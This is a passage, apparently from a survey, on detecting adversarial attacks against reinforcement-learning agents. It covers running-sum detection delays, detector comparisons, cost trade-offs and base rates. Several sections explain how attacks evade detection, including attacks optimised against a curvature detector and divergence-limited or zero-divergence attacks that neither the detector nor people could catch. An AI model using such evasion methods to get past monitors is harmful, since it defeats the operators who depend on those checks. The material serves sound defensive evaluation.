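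How short a delay can be depends on how much evidence each step provides and how rare false alarms must be. For the running sum, or CUSUM, a simple formula relates the three. The version described earlier adds up the scores themselves. In the textbook version, each step adds the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

$$g_t=\max\left(0,\; g_{t-1}+\ln\frac{f_1(z_t)}{f_0(z_t)}\right)$$

Here $f_0(z_t)$ is the probability density of the score $z_t$ in clean play, and $f_1(z_t)$ is its density under attack. Scores more typical of an attack raise the sum, and scores more typical of clean play lower it, though never below zero. The detector raises an alarm when $g_t$ reaches a threshold $h$.

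In clean play, the product of these ratios has an expected value of 1, however many steps it covers. The chance that it ever reaches $e^h$ is therefore at most $e^{-h}$. The sum restarts whenever it falls to zero, so a false alarm takes at least $e^h$ starts on average, and at least as many steps. A threshold of $h=\ln\gamma$ is therefore enough to keep the mean time between false alarms at $\gamma$ steps or more.

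Under attack, the sum rises by $D$ per step on average, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the attacked scores from the clean ones. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The sum needs about $h/D$ steps to reach the threshold, so

$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{\ln\gamma}{D}$$

With a divergence of 0.05 nats per step and one false alarm in 10,000 steps, the delay is 9.21/0.05, or about 184 steps.

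| Divergence per step | One false alarm in 10,000 steps | One false alarm in 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 nats | 461 steps | 691 steps |
| 0.05 nats | 184 steps | 276 steps |
| 0.2 nats | 46 steps | 69 steps |
| 1 nat | 9 steps | 14 steps |

Making false alarms a hundred times rarer lengthens the detection delay by only half, but halving the divergence doubles the delay. At one false alarm per 10,000 steps, about 5% of clean 500-step episodes will contain an alarm. Detecting an attack within 334 steps at that rate requires a divergence of at least 0.028 nats per step, and detecting it within 50 steps requires 0.18.

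The formula becomes accurate only when false alarms are very rare. At one false alarm in 10,000 steps, it can overestimate the delay. For normally distributed scores with a divergence of 0.05 nats, a threshold of 9.2 gives one false alarm in roughly 290,000 steps. A threshold of 5.9 gives one in 10,000, with a delay of about 105 steps instead of 184. The operator can find this threshold by calibrating on clean episodes.

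If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.05 nats corresponds to an attack that raises every score by 0.32. The AUROC over single steps is then only 0.59, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. A running sum can still detect the attack within 200 steps if the attack lasts that long. PEDM, by contrast, had an AUROC of 0.874, but its threshold kept it silent for most of the available time.

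However, the calculation assumes that the operator knows how the attack changes the scores. In practice, the operator has to guess, usually by choosing the allowance that is subtracted from the sum at each step. If the allowance is 0.5 and the attack raises scores by only 0.3, the sum drifts downwards during the attack and may never cross the threshold. The formula also assumes that scores at different steps are independent. When consecutive scores are nearly identical, each new one adds less evidence than the formula counts, and runs of high clean scores cause more false alarms.

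### DEXTER and its running sum

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much a running sum helps when the disturbance is spread over time. Their detector, DEXTER, scores ten-step windows with isolation forests, as *DEEDEE* does, but computes many more statistics for each variable, including the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. They also built DEXTER+C and PEDM+C, which feed the scores from DEXTER and PEDM into a running sum, and aimed for false alarms in 1% of clean episodes.

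In the main tests comparing PEDM and DEXTER, the observations or states contain noise from the start of the episode. At a random step, the noise becomes correlated over time without becoming stronger. A smudged camera lens similarly produces the same error frame after frame. PEDM evaluates one transition at a time, so it barely detects the change. In the simplest test, where the observation consists of noise alone, PEDM's AUROC was 0.51 and PEDM+C never fired. DEXTER's AUROC was 0.89, and DEXTER+C took 19.8 steps on average to fire.

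They also ran both detectors on older tests with faults such as noisy actions or a changed force. These include some of the clearest cases of a good AUROC with a silent alarm:

| Severe fault | PEDM: AUROC | PEDM+C: steps | DEXTER: AUROC | DEXTER+C: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, force vector | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.56 | 200.0 |
| Cart-pole, action offset | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.71 | 52.8 |
| Reacher, force vector | 0.98 | 200.8 | 0.69 | 55.2 |
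| Reacher, action factor | 0.95 | 196.6 | 0.69 | 53.3 |
| Reacher, action noise | 0.99 | 52.7 | 0.62 | 129.9 |

When a detector stays silent, Nasvytis and colleagues record its delay as the full length of the episode, which appears to be 200 steps for the cart-pole and 201 for Reacher, a simulated robot arm. By this measure, PEDM+C almost never fired on Reacher's force fault, even though PEDM's AUROC was 0.98. DEXTER+C took 55 steps, although DEXTER's AUROC was only 0.69. PEDM+C probably stayed silent because PEDM's prediction errors add up to a large sum in a few clean Reacher episodes, which sets the threshold too high for the fault to cross. The 52.7-step delay for noisy actions may also include misses, since up to 26% of those episodes could have been silent.

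DEXTER+C's detection times are oddly uniform. In 16 of the 20 older tests, it took between 42 and 56 steps to raise an alarm, and for 8 of the 10 kinds of fault it was slower on the severe version than on the minor one. Nasvytis and colleagues attribute DEXTER's weaker results on severe faults to the window it needs. DEXTER+C's alarm times on clean episodes would help show how much its alarms depend on the faults.

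The published algorithm has a flaw that raises the false alarm rate. To set the threshold, it sums the differences between clean scores and their mean and lets the sum go negative. In live use, it resets the sum to zero whenever it would go negative, so the live sum is always at least as high as the calibration sum would be for the same scores. If the scores are independent, this roughly doubles the false positive rate per episode, from the intended 1% to about 2%. The effect on the results depends on whether the code follows the printed steps.

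DEXTER+C also subtracts only the clean mean, with no allowance, so the sum doesn't tend to fall in clean play. It wanders randomly, and the threshold has to be high enough to tolerate this. Suppose an attack raises every score by one standard deviation from the start of a 200-step episode, and false alarms are allowed in 1% of clean episodes. If scores are independent and normal, the sum takes about 40 steps to reach the threshold without an allowance, but only about 16 with an allowance of half a standard deviation.

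### Scores that are too normal

Running sums are usually set up to detect rising scores, but an attack can also lower the scores. This problem arises with detectors that judge behavior by its probability. *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025) presents such a detector for teams of cooperating agents with continuous actions, such as a force or a steering angle. The detector needs no central monitor and uses only what each agent can observe. Neural networks predict the other agents' normal behavior as a multivariate normal distribution, and the detector derives its score from the predicted density.

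If an action has $d$ components and the prediction is correct, half the squared Mahalanobis distance between the action and its predicted mean averages $d/2$, with a variance of $d/2$. For two components, the average and standard deviation are both 1. These values are known in advance, so an operator can standardize the score without estimating its spread in every situation. However, a network that underestimates the natural variation would make clean play look suspicious.

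Suppose an attack makes one agent take exactly the predicted average action at every step, so the distance is always zero. A sum that detects only high scores would not flag this agent, even though an unattacked agent's actions would vary. The operator can run a second sum on the negated score to catch such attacks, but the two sums must then share the allowed false alarms.

A detector's performance can depend heavily on whether high scores, low scores or both count as suspicious. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility*, Mittag and colleagues tested their score on a simplified version of Breakout. AUROC was 0.491 when high values counted as suspicious and 0.548 when low values did. It rose to 0.922 when they measured how far the score lay from its usual value in either direction.

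### Short delays at a loose threshold

That score comes from ACTI, a detector that uses two models of how the environment changes. One predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the other predicts the current state from the next state and the same action. ACTI takes the difference between the log-likelihoods the two models assign to a transition. It subtracts the clean average for that time step, divides by the clean standard deviation, and averages the absolute result over the last 20 steps.

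Mittag and colleagues named their method after the idea that abnormal transitions might be unusually hard to reverse, but it didn't need the reverse model. They recommend a version with only the forward model, which had much the same AUROC as the full one and fired 2.2 steps sooner on average. More of the benefit came from how the models' scores were processed. At medium fault severity, comparing each score with the clean average for its own time step, instead of one overall average, shortened the detection delay by about 16 steps. Averaging scores over 20 steps raised AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 at the same severity, but lengthened the delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps.

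The study compares fifteen detectors in six environments, using the four kinds of fault that could be scaled properly in all six. Every detector except DEXTER+C uses the 95th percentile of its clean step scores as its threshold. The table gives results for six of the detectors and a calculated value for random flags.

| Detector | Clean steps flagged | Mean delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 5.0% | 11.1 |
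| Forward reconstruction error | 5.0% | 11.8 |
| PEDM | 4.9% | 12.5 |
| Windowed features | 4.9% | 38.9 |
| DEXTER | 4.9% | 46.4 |
| DEXTER+C | 4.2% | 131.8 |
| Random flags (calculated) | 5% | 19 |

PEDM's delay is 12.5 steps here, compared with 272 in OOD-RL-Bench. The environments and faults differ, but the easier faults can't fully explain the change, because PEDM averaged at least 115 steps for every fault in the earlier tests. Most of the difference probably comes from the lower threshold, which also makes the false alarm rate far higher. If a single flagged step interrupts the episode and errors are independent, a detector that flags 5% of clean steps interrupts nearly every clean episode.

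Random flags would also have a shorter delay than the windowed detector or DEXTER, but those two aren't necessarily worse than random. Their false flags probably come in runs, so chance alarms would take longer to appear, and silent episodes recorded at the final step may raise their average delays. ACTI's 11-step delay could likewise be much better than chance, because its scores overlap heavily from one step to the next. To find out, a tester would have to measure how long each detector takes to raise its first alarm in the clean twin, counting from the same step.

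DEXTER+C has the longest delay, at 131.8 steps, and also a much stricter alarm than the others. Its threshold comes from the highest sum in each clean episode, so only about one clean episode in twenty should contain an alarm. The 4.2% of clean steps it flags can come from a few episodes, since a running sum tends to stay high once it has crossed the threshold. We therefore can't tell from these delays whether DEXTER+C is slower than DEXTER at the same false positive rate per episode.

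Drift appeared again in the null test, where eight of the fifteen detectors, including PEDM and ACTI, distinguished later from earlier steps of clean episodes. All fifteen passed a separate check that their matched-time results were due to the faults and not chance.

Delays measured in steps also leave out the time a detector needs to compute its score. In the study, the median time per step was 1.7 microseconds for ACTI, 0.2 milliseconds for PEDM and 18 milliseconds for DEXTER, with a maximum of 117 milliseconds in Breakout. At 60 steps per second, a new observation arrives every 17 milliseconds. DEXTER would fall further behind as the episode goes on, and its alarm would come later than the step count suggests, unless the operator used faster hardware or scored only some of the steps.

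## Which attacks a detection rate speaks for

A tester can measure a detector's false positive rate from clean play alone, but measuring its true positive rate also requires attacked episodes, and someone has to choose the attacks. The true positive rate depends on that choice as well as on the detector, because the same detector at the same threshold can catch nearly all attacks of one kind and almost none of another.

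Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen compared their curvature detector with an older one by Roth and colleagues, which adds random noise to an observation and measures how the odds between actions change. They set the thresholds so that each detector flagged 1% of clean observations. The table shows the share of attacked observations that each detector flagged in two Atari games. The last three attacks listed search for a very small change that alters the action.

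| Attack | Robotank: curvature | Robotank: Roth | Seaquest: curvature | Seaquest: Roth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.9% | 91.1% | 99.5% | 40.3% |
| DeepFool | 90.0% | 60.7% | 86.0% | 23.4% |
| Elastic Net | 81.5% | 5.6% | 68.7% | 1.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 71.3% | 3.2% | 72.3% | 0.4% |

In Robotank, Roth's detector catches 91% of FGSM attacks and 3% of Carlini–Wagner attacks. In Seaquest, it flags Carlini–Wagner observations less often than clean ones.

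An average detection rate over several attacks hides the differences between them. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested six attacks, and the curvature detector's average rate in Seaquest is 87%. But its lowest rate is 69%, against Elastic Net, and an attacker who can choose among the six will use that one. The lowest rate in a test is therefore more useful to an operator than the average, although an untested attack may evade detection even more often.

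### The size of the change

Larger changes to an agent's observations are usually easier to detect. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues measured this in *Illusory Attacks* (2022), using two earlier attacks on simulated control tasks. SA-MDP uses reinforcement learning to find changes that lower the agent's return, and MNP looks for small changes that mislead the policy. The researchers limited the Euclidean length of the change at each step, measured after scaling the observations.

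| Task and attack | Clean return | Limit 0.05: detected | Limit 0.05: return | Limit 0.2: detected | Limit 0.2: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, SA-MDP | 500 | 80.5% | 9.4 | 100% | 9.3 |
| CartPole, MNP | 500 | 86.9% | 485.0 | 100% | 18.3 |
| Pendulum, SA-MDP | −189 | 76.3% | −797 | 100% | −1,387 |
| Hopper, SA-MDP | 958 | 87.4% | 144 | 95.6% | −762 |

In CartPole, the larger SA-MDP attack does no more damage than the smaller one, but the detector catches the larger attack every time and the smaller one only four times in five. A sensible attacker would therefore choose the smaller attack. A tester who tried only the larger attack, with its limit of 0.2, would report perfect detection.

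Limits from different studies are hard to compare because some apply to each pixel and others to the length (Euclidean norm) of the whole change. Lin and colleagues let each pixel move by up to 0.003. Their agent receives four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 values, so if all of them move by 0.003, the change has a length of $0.003\sqrt{28224}$, or about 0.5. That is more than a limit of 0.2 on the length would allow.

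Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) argue in *RoAd-RL* that robustness claims are hard to compare because of such differences in attack settings, size limits and metrics. Their software library runs attacks and defences through one procedure, at several sizes of change to the observations. It includes a simple detector that replaces suspicious observations with the last clean one, but its metrics cover returns, risk, safety and sensitivity to the size of the change, not detection or false alarms. Its "AUC" is the area under a curve plotted against the size of the change, not the AUROC.

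### The number of attacked steps

An attacker who alters fewer observations gives the detector fewer chances to catch the attack. Suppose a detector flags 5% of attacked steps, with independent errors, and raises the alarm at the first flag. It is almost certain to fire if the attacker alters half of a 500-step episode, but it fires in only about 23% of episodes if the attacker alters five steps. Altering so few steps is realistic, since the attacks on Breakout by Qu and colleagues needed only 1% of frames.

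Per-step precision also depends on the share of steps that are attacked. A detector that flags 90% of attacked steps and 1% of clean ones has a precision of 99% when half of the steps are attacked, but only 48% when 1% are.

Lin and colleagues measured detection in the easier setting. Their 2017 test of visual foresight, the frame-prediction detector described earlier, covered five Atari games and three attacks, with a 50% chance of an attack at each step. They ran each game five times and plotted precision against recall for single frames. Their detector compared favourably with three detectors designed for image classification, which use only the current frame. The test was early evidence that an agent's past observations and actions help reveal an attack. But the curves don't give a false positive rate per episode or show how well the detector would find a few altered frames in a long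 game.

### Attacks that fail

Lin and colleagues don't count altered frames that leave the agent's action unchanged, because including them can inflate a detector's detection rate. But leaving them out can raise or lower the rate, depending on the detector. Suppose that of 500 altered frames, 300 change the action (successful attacks) and 200 don't (failed attacks). A detector that looks for traces in the pixels flags 120 of the successful attacks and all of the failed ones. Its detection rate is 64% if failed attacks count and 40% if they don't. A second detector, which compares actions as visual foresight does, flags 270 of the successful attacks and 20 of the failed ones. Excluding failed attacks raises its rate from 58% to 90%.

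The tester must also decide whether to count the excluded frames as clean or leave them out. If the first detector never flags an unaltered frame, its precision is 100% when the excluded frames are left out, but 37.5% when they count as clean, because it then has 200 false positives.

A changed action is a poor measure of whether an attack succeeded over a whole episode, because the agent may recover. In CartPole, the agent still earned a return of 485 out of 500 under the smaller MNP attack, which the detector caught in 87% of episodes. These all count as attacked episodes under the definition used here. A tester can keep that definition and also report the detection rate for episodes in which the return fell below a level chosen in advance.

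### Attackers who know about the detector

Most detection rates come from attacks that ignore the detector. Lin and colleagues assumed such an attacker and called defence against one who knows about the detector an open problem. They argued, but didn't test, that visual foresight would be hard to evade. An attacker can't change frames the agent has already stored, so would have to start the attack earlier to mislead the frame predictor, which would expose more altered frames.

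Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested informed attackers. They first used a method that had already defeated Roth's detector in image classification. It cut the detection rate of Roth's detector to between 0.6% and 1.6%, about the same as its 1% false positive rate. The curvature detector still caught 86% to 99% of adversarial observations.

In their second attempt, they modified the Carlini–Wagner attack with the added aim of keeping the curvature score low. The table compares this version with the ordinary one, again at a false positive rate of 1% per observation.

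| Game | Ordinary attack detected | Informed attack detected |
|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 98.8% | 84.9% |
| Alien | 94.5% | 44.5% |
| Riverraid | 91.0% | 65.0% |
| Boxing | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| Pong | 85.0% | 71.2% |
| Seaquest | 72.3% | 38.1% |
| Robotank | 71.3% | 65.7% |

In Seaquest, the curvature detector caught 95.5% of the first informed attack and 38.1% of the second. Testing only the first attack would have made the detector seem nearly immune to evasion. Its detection rate against the best possible attack is at most 38.1%, since a better search might find an attack that it misses more often.

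The researchers found that attacks became less effective as they became harder to detect. They therefore considered only settings that kept at least 90% of the attack's impact. An attacker willing to give up more impact could probably lower the detection rate further.

These rates also depend on a threshold that, as shown earlier, is too loose for whole episodes. At a stricter threshold, the curvature detector would catch fewer attacked observations.

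### From a detector to a robust policy

Theory also gives reason to doubt claims of near-perfect detection. Florian Tramèr proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) that a sufficiently reliable detector can be turned into a robust classifier. For an agent that chooses among a few actions, the argument is as follows.

Suppose a detector accepts every clean observation and flags every change of size up to $\epsilon$ that makes the policy choose a wrong action. A defender can then use it to find a right action whenever an attacker has altered an observation by at most $\epsilon/2$. The defender searches all observations within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered one for one that the detector accepts, and uses the policy's action there. The search always succeeds because the clean original is within range. Any observation it finds is within $\epsilon$ of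 the original, so the detector would have flagged it if the policy's action there were wrong.

The detector and the policy together therefore withstand any attack of size $\epsilon/2$. The search would take far too long to be practical, but the result is useful for checking claims about detection. Anyone who claims to detect every harmful change up to $\epsilon = 0.04$ is also claiming that a policy can withstand changes of 0.02, a size at which even Tekgul and Marchal's robustly trained Pong agent lost heavily. That may be true, but a tester should first ask whether the attacks in the test were strong enough.

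The argument applies to detectors that judge one observation at a time and catch nearly all attacks up to a given size. It doesn't rule out a detector that catches 60% of attacks, or one that combines evidence from many steps.

### A detection rate on 1,000 attacked states

A newer attack paper shows that a detection rate is incomplete on its own. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) present AAT, an attack whose changes are correlated from one step to the next. To test how well it evades detection, they ran two detectors on 1,000 attacked states per attack in each of three Atari games. They define the detection rate as the fraction of tested states that were detected.

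In Pong, the two detectors caught 45% and 35% of AAT's states, while their detection rates for FGSM were mostly above 70% across the games. He and colleagues conclude that AAT evades detection effectively. But they calculate these rates only from attacked states and report them without a false positive rate. A detector that flagged 45% of all states at random would also catch 45% of the attacked ones. If the detectors flag hardly any clean states, 45% is a high detection rate for a single state.

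The comparison between attacks is more informative, as long as each detector kept the same threshold throughout. It suggests that AAT is harder to detect than FGSM when states are tested one at a time, but this may not hold over a whole episode. If a detector flags each attacked state independently with a probability of 35%, it will flag at least one of ten attacked states 99% of the time. Detections of correlated changes may cluster, which would lower this figure. But a detector that processes sequences might use the correlation to detect the attack, and tests on separate states can't measure this.

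### The most that any detector can catch

The false positive rate and the detection rate are linked by how much attacked episodes differ from clean ones. Let $\alpha$ be the false positive rate per episode and $q$ the detection rate. Franzmeyer and colleagues use a standard result from hypothesis testing, which in this notation is

$$\alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{q}+(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-q}\;\le\;D$$

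Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of clean episodes from attacked ones, based on all the input the detector receives during an episode. $D$ averages over clean episodes, whereas the divergence in the running-sum formula averages over attacked ones.

The left side is also a divergence. It measures how far apart the detector's output distributions are on clean and attacked episodes, where the detector raises an alarm with probability $\alpha$ on clean episodes and $q$ on attacked ones. Reducing an episode to alarm or no alarm discards information, which can't make the two kinds of episode easier to tell apart, so the left side can't exceed $D$.

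With a false positive rate of 3% and a divergence of 0.1 nats, the highest detection rate that satisfies the inequality is about 17%. At $q = 0.17$ the left side is 0.099, and at $q = 0.18$ it is 0.109, which exceeds the limit of 0.1. No detector can do better, whatever its design or training data. Catching half of the attacks at this false positive rate would require a divergence of at least 0.56 nats.

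| Divergence per episode | Highest detection rate at 1% false positives | Highest detection rate at 3% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 3% |
| 0.01 nats | 3% | 6% |
| 0.1 nats | 13% | 17% |
| 0.5 nats | 42% | 47% |
| 1 nat | 65% | 69% |

A real detector may fall well short of these limits, because it doesn't know exactly how clean and attacked episodes differ.

The limits apply to a single episode. If an attacker repeats the same attack in independent episodes, the divergences add up. Ten episodes at 0.1 nats each give 1 nat, and an alarm based on all ten together could catch at most 69% of such attacks while raising a false alarm on 3% of clean groups of ten. With thirty episodes, the limit is 96%.

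### When more data doesn't help

If the divergence is zero, no episode provides any evidence, so thirty episodes are no more informative than one. The detector then raises an alarm equally often on clean and attacked episodes. Franzmeyer and colleagues write that both error rates are one half in this case, but other values are possible. A detector with a 3% false positive rate, for example, would miss 97% of attacks.

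A one-step example from their paper shows how an attack can do harm without any divergence. The environment starts in state A with probability 1/3 and in state B with probability 2/3. The agent observes the state and picks one of two actions, which ends the episode. Without an attack, the expected return is 1. The reported returns fit a reward of 2 for the right action in A, 1/2 for the right action in B, and 0 for a wrong action.

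An attacker who always shows the wrong state reduces the return to 0, but the agent then sees A two-thirds of the time instead of one-third. From a single episode, the best alarm with a 3% false positive rate would catch only 6% of these attacks. After 100 episodes, the agent would have seen A about 67 times instead of 33, which would be very hard to explain by chance.

A more careful attacker always shows B when the state is A, but shows A only half the time when the state is B. The agent then sees A with probability $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac23 = \tfrac13$, as in clean play. Its actions depend only on what it sees, so they also follow their usual pattern. The divergence is zero, and the attack can't be detected from any number of episodes. The agent acts correctly only when the state is B and the attacker shows B, and its return is 1/6.

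This works only because the starting state is random. If a deterministic agent always starts from the same state in a deterministic simulator, all clean episodes are identical, and any altered observation does not match them. The attacker must also be allowed to change the observation enough to make one valid situation look like another, and that change may be large.

Zero divergence also applies only to what the detector can see. In the example, an operator who knew the true returns would notice the drop from 1 to 1/6. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume the agent has no such independent signal during use, though a second sensor that the attacker can't alter would provide one. They recommend protecting hardware and observation channels as well as improving detectors.

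### Detection in four control tasks

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested whether a working detector would miss attacks with a small divergence. They used four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), holding a pendulum upright (Pendulum), and moving a body forward (Hopper and HalfCheetah). The detector was PEDM with a running sum, tuned to raise an alarm on 3% of clean episodes. They ran 200 episodes on each of five random seeds.

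The table gives the share of episodes with an alarm. The size limit was 0.2 for SA-MDP and the divergence-limited attack, and 1 for the zero-divergence attack.

| Task | Clean | SA-MDP | Divergence-limited | Zero divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 3.2% | 100% | 3.7% | 3.1% |
| Pendulum | 3.2% | 100% | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| Hopper | 2.8% | 95.6% | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| HalfCheetah | 3.1% | 100% | 0% | 2.9% |

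A tester who had tried only SA-MDP would have reported a detection rate of at least 95% at a false positive rate of 3%. Both figures would be correct, but the same alarm misses more than 96% of the divergence-limited attacks. For the zero-divergence attack, the alarm rate differs from the rate on clean episodes by less than a percentage point, as the bound predicts.

The result for the divergence-limited attack is weaker evidence about detectors in general, because the researchers adjusted the divergence limit in each task to the sensitivity of this particular detector. Another detector might catch more of these attacks. In HalfCheetah, about 3% of clean episodes triggered the alarm but 0% of attacked episodes did, so the attacked episodes must differ from clean ones. They appear to have unusually low scores, and a second alarm for low scores might detect some of them.

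The researchers also asked ten graduate-level students to spot the attacks. The students first watched a video of each unattacked system. They then viewed 18 Pendulum clips of 100 frames and 24 CartPole clips of 10 frames, and marked any that didn't seem to show the same system.

| Clips | Marked as different |
|---|---|
| Unattacked | 34.2% |
| SA-MDP | 81.4% |
| MNP (CartPole only) | 83.3% |
| Divergence-limited | 32.4% |

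People noticed the earlier attacks but marked the divergence-limited clips about as often as the unattacked ones. Their false positive rate was 34%, more than ten times the detector's. The study is too small to show that people can't see divergence-limited attacks at all. Its percentages fit 108 judgements each of divergence-limited and unattacked clips, which would be nine sets of answers, not ten. Even if all the judgements were independent, people's true marking rate could be about ten percentage points higher for divergence-limited clips than for unattacked ones. Longer clips might also make the attacks easier to see.

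### How much harm these attacks do

One reply is that an attacker who must keep the divergence small can't do as much damage. The one-step example supports this, since the undetectable attack leaves a return of 1/6 where the obvious one leaves 0. But it still destroys five-sixths of the original return. In the control tasks, the cost to the attacker varied widely:

| Task | Clean return | SA-MDP | Divergence-limited | Zero divergence |
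|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 9 | 11 | 30 |
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 | −980 | −1,205 |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 | −261 | 679 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 | −241 | 6 |

The divergence-limited attack caused between 66% and nearly 100% of the loss that SA-MDP caused. For the zero-divergence attack, the share ranged from 16% in Hopper to 96% in CartPole. The reply is therefore convincing for the zero-divergence attack in Hopper, where the agent kept most of its return. It fails in CartPole, where the pole fell almost as soon as it did under SA-MDP, although the detector couldn't distinguish the attack from clean play.

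He and colleagues found a similar weakening in Breakout. PIA, one of the attacks they compared with AAT, keeps altered observations close to the distribution of normal ones, and they say that this restriction weakens it. PIA still cut a DQN agent's average return by 90%, from 356 to 35, while AAT reduced it to 7.

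## The cost of a missed attack and the cost of a false alarm

Whether catching more attacks is worth the extra false alarms depends on how common attacks are and how much each kind of error costs.

Let $b$ be the base rate, the share of all episodes that an attacker interferes with. A false alarm costs $C_F$, and a missed attack costs $C_M$ more than one the detector catches. With a false positive rate of $\alpha$ and a detection rate of $q$, both per episode, the expected cost of errors per episode is

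$$(1-b)\,\alpha\,C_F+b\,(1-q)\,C_M$$

Only the ratio of the two costs affects the choice of detector or threshold, so the examples below set the cost of a false alarm to 1.

### Two detectors over 10,000 episodes

Suppose an agent plays 10,000 episodes and an attacker interferes in 10 of them. Detector A has a false positive rate of 0.1% and catches 20% of attacks. Detector B has a false positive rate of 5% and catches 95%.

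| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in 9,990 clean episodes | 10 | 500 |
| Missed attacks out of 10 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 10 | 90 | 505 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 1,000 | 8,010 | 1,000 |

Detector A has the lower total cost when a miss costs 10 times as much as a false alarm, and detector B has the lower total cost when a miss costs 1,000 times as much. The totals are equal at a ratio of about 65, because B raises 490 more false alarms than A and catches 7.5 more attacks.

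The operator could also use no detector or treat every episode as attacked. Using no detector has the lowest cost if a miss costs less than 5. Treating every episode as attacked has the lowest cost if a miss costs more than about 19,000, but in that case the operator probably shouldn't run the agent.

### The best threshold on the ROC curve

The same reasoning gives the best threshold for a single detector. A slightly lower threshold raises the false positive rate by $d\alpha$ and the detection rate by $dq$. The extra false alarms cost $(1-b)\,C_F\,d\alpha$, and the extra detections save $b\,C_M\,dq$. Lowering the threshold pays until the two are equal, so at the best threshold the slope of the ROC curve is

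$$\frac{dq}{d\alpha}=\frac{(1-b)\,C_F}{b\,C_M}$$

With 10 attacks in 10,000 episodes, the slope is 999 divided by the cost of a miss. If a miss costs 10, the slope is about 100, which puts the best threshold on the steep part of the curve near the left edge. If a miss costs 1,000, the slope is about 1, and the best threshold is much lower.

Suppose episode scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and mean 0 for clean episodes and 3 for attacked ones. The AUROC is then 0.98. The table compares the two best thresholds with the conventional choice of a 1% false positive rate.

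| Threshold | False positive rate | Detection rate | Total cost, miss costs 10 | Total cost, miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.03 | 0.12% | 49% | 63 | 5,150 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 75% | 125 | 2,600 |
| 1.50 | 6.7% | 93% | 674 | 1,340 |

The conventional threshold is a poor choice in both cases. If a miss costs 10, using this threshold costs more than having no detector, which would cost 100. If a miss costs 1,000, using it costs about twice as much as using the best threshold.

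Finding the best threshold requires the detection rate at each threshold, so clean episodes alone aren't enough.

### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

If 10 out of 10,000 episodes are attacked, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate raises 9 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are real.

Axelsson made this argument about computer intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small computer network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 produces one false alarm a day, so two-thirds of alarms are real. A rate of 1 in 1,000 produces 100 false alarms a day, so only 2% of alarms are real. In the published tests he found, several detectors had false positive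 rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than his scenario required.

For two-thirds of alarms to be real in the 10,000-episode example, even a detector that catches every attack would need a false positive rate of 0.05% or less. The conformal rule needs at least 1,999 calibration episodes to guarantee that rate. Confirming it with 95% confidence takes another 5,990 clean episodes with no false alarms.

The operator also learns little when there is no alarm. In this example, 99.99% of episodes without an alarm are clean, but 99.9% would be clean even if the detector never fired.

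The cost formula doesn't include the share of alarms that are real. When a miss costs 1,000, B has the lower cost, even though fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. But the formula assumes that someone acts on every alarm, and Axelsson doubts that people will. He expects a security officer to learn to ignore a detector that is usually wrong, even if the officer has time to investigate every alarm. His evidence comes from studies of power stations, mills and ships, because he found no such experiments in intrusion detection. He interprets them as showing that most operators would have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings were false.

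If the operator acts on only one in ten of B's alarms, chosen at random, B effectively catches 9.5% of attacks. At 1,000 per miss, B's total cost rises from 1,000 to 9,100, which is more than A's. B's advantage therefore depends on a response that stays reliable when there are many alarms, such as an automatic one.

### A cheap second check

One reply to the base-rate argument is that an alarm can trigger a simple check first, such as a comparison with another sensor. The operator then suspends the episode only if the check confirms the attack.

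Suppose B's alarms lead to a check that costs 0.1 and confirms 90% of real attacks and 5% of false alarms. False suspensions fall from 500 to 25, and the share of suspensions that are justified rises from 2% to about 25%.

| Cost of a miss | Detector A | Detector B | B with second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 505 | 90 |
| 100 | 810 | 550 | 221 |
| 1,000 | 8,010 | 1,000 | 1,526 |

B with the check has the lowest cost of the three when a miss costs between about 10 and 446. Above about 446, the attacks that the check wrongly dismisses cost more than the false suspensions it prevents. So the reply is right that the base rate alone doesn't make a detector useless, but adding a second check isn't always an improvement.

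The check must also be fast enough to leave time for a response, and it must make different mistakes from the detector. If both examine the same camera image, an unusual but harmless scene may set off false alarms in both. A separate sensor that the attacker can't alter would be much better.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* also starts from the dilemma that acting on every alarm is expensive but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies, another alternative to responding to every alarm immediately.

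### When the alarm suspends the game

The cost of a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. For tasks that can end badly, Tekgul and Marchal propose using the alarm to suspend the episode before the bad result occurs. They tested this in Pong with AD³, their detector based on the agent's actions. They counted a game as lost only if the computer opponent reached 21 points first and AD³ raised no alarm before the game ended.

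The table gives the share of ten games that the DQN agent lost when the attacker could shift each pixel by up to 0.02. UAP-S and UAP-O both add a perturbation computed in advance, and UAP-O uses the same pattern on all four frames that the agent sees at once.

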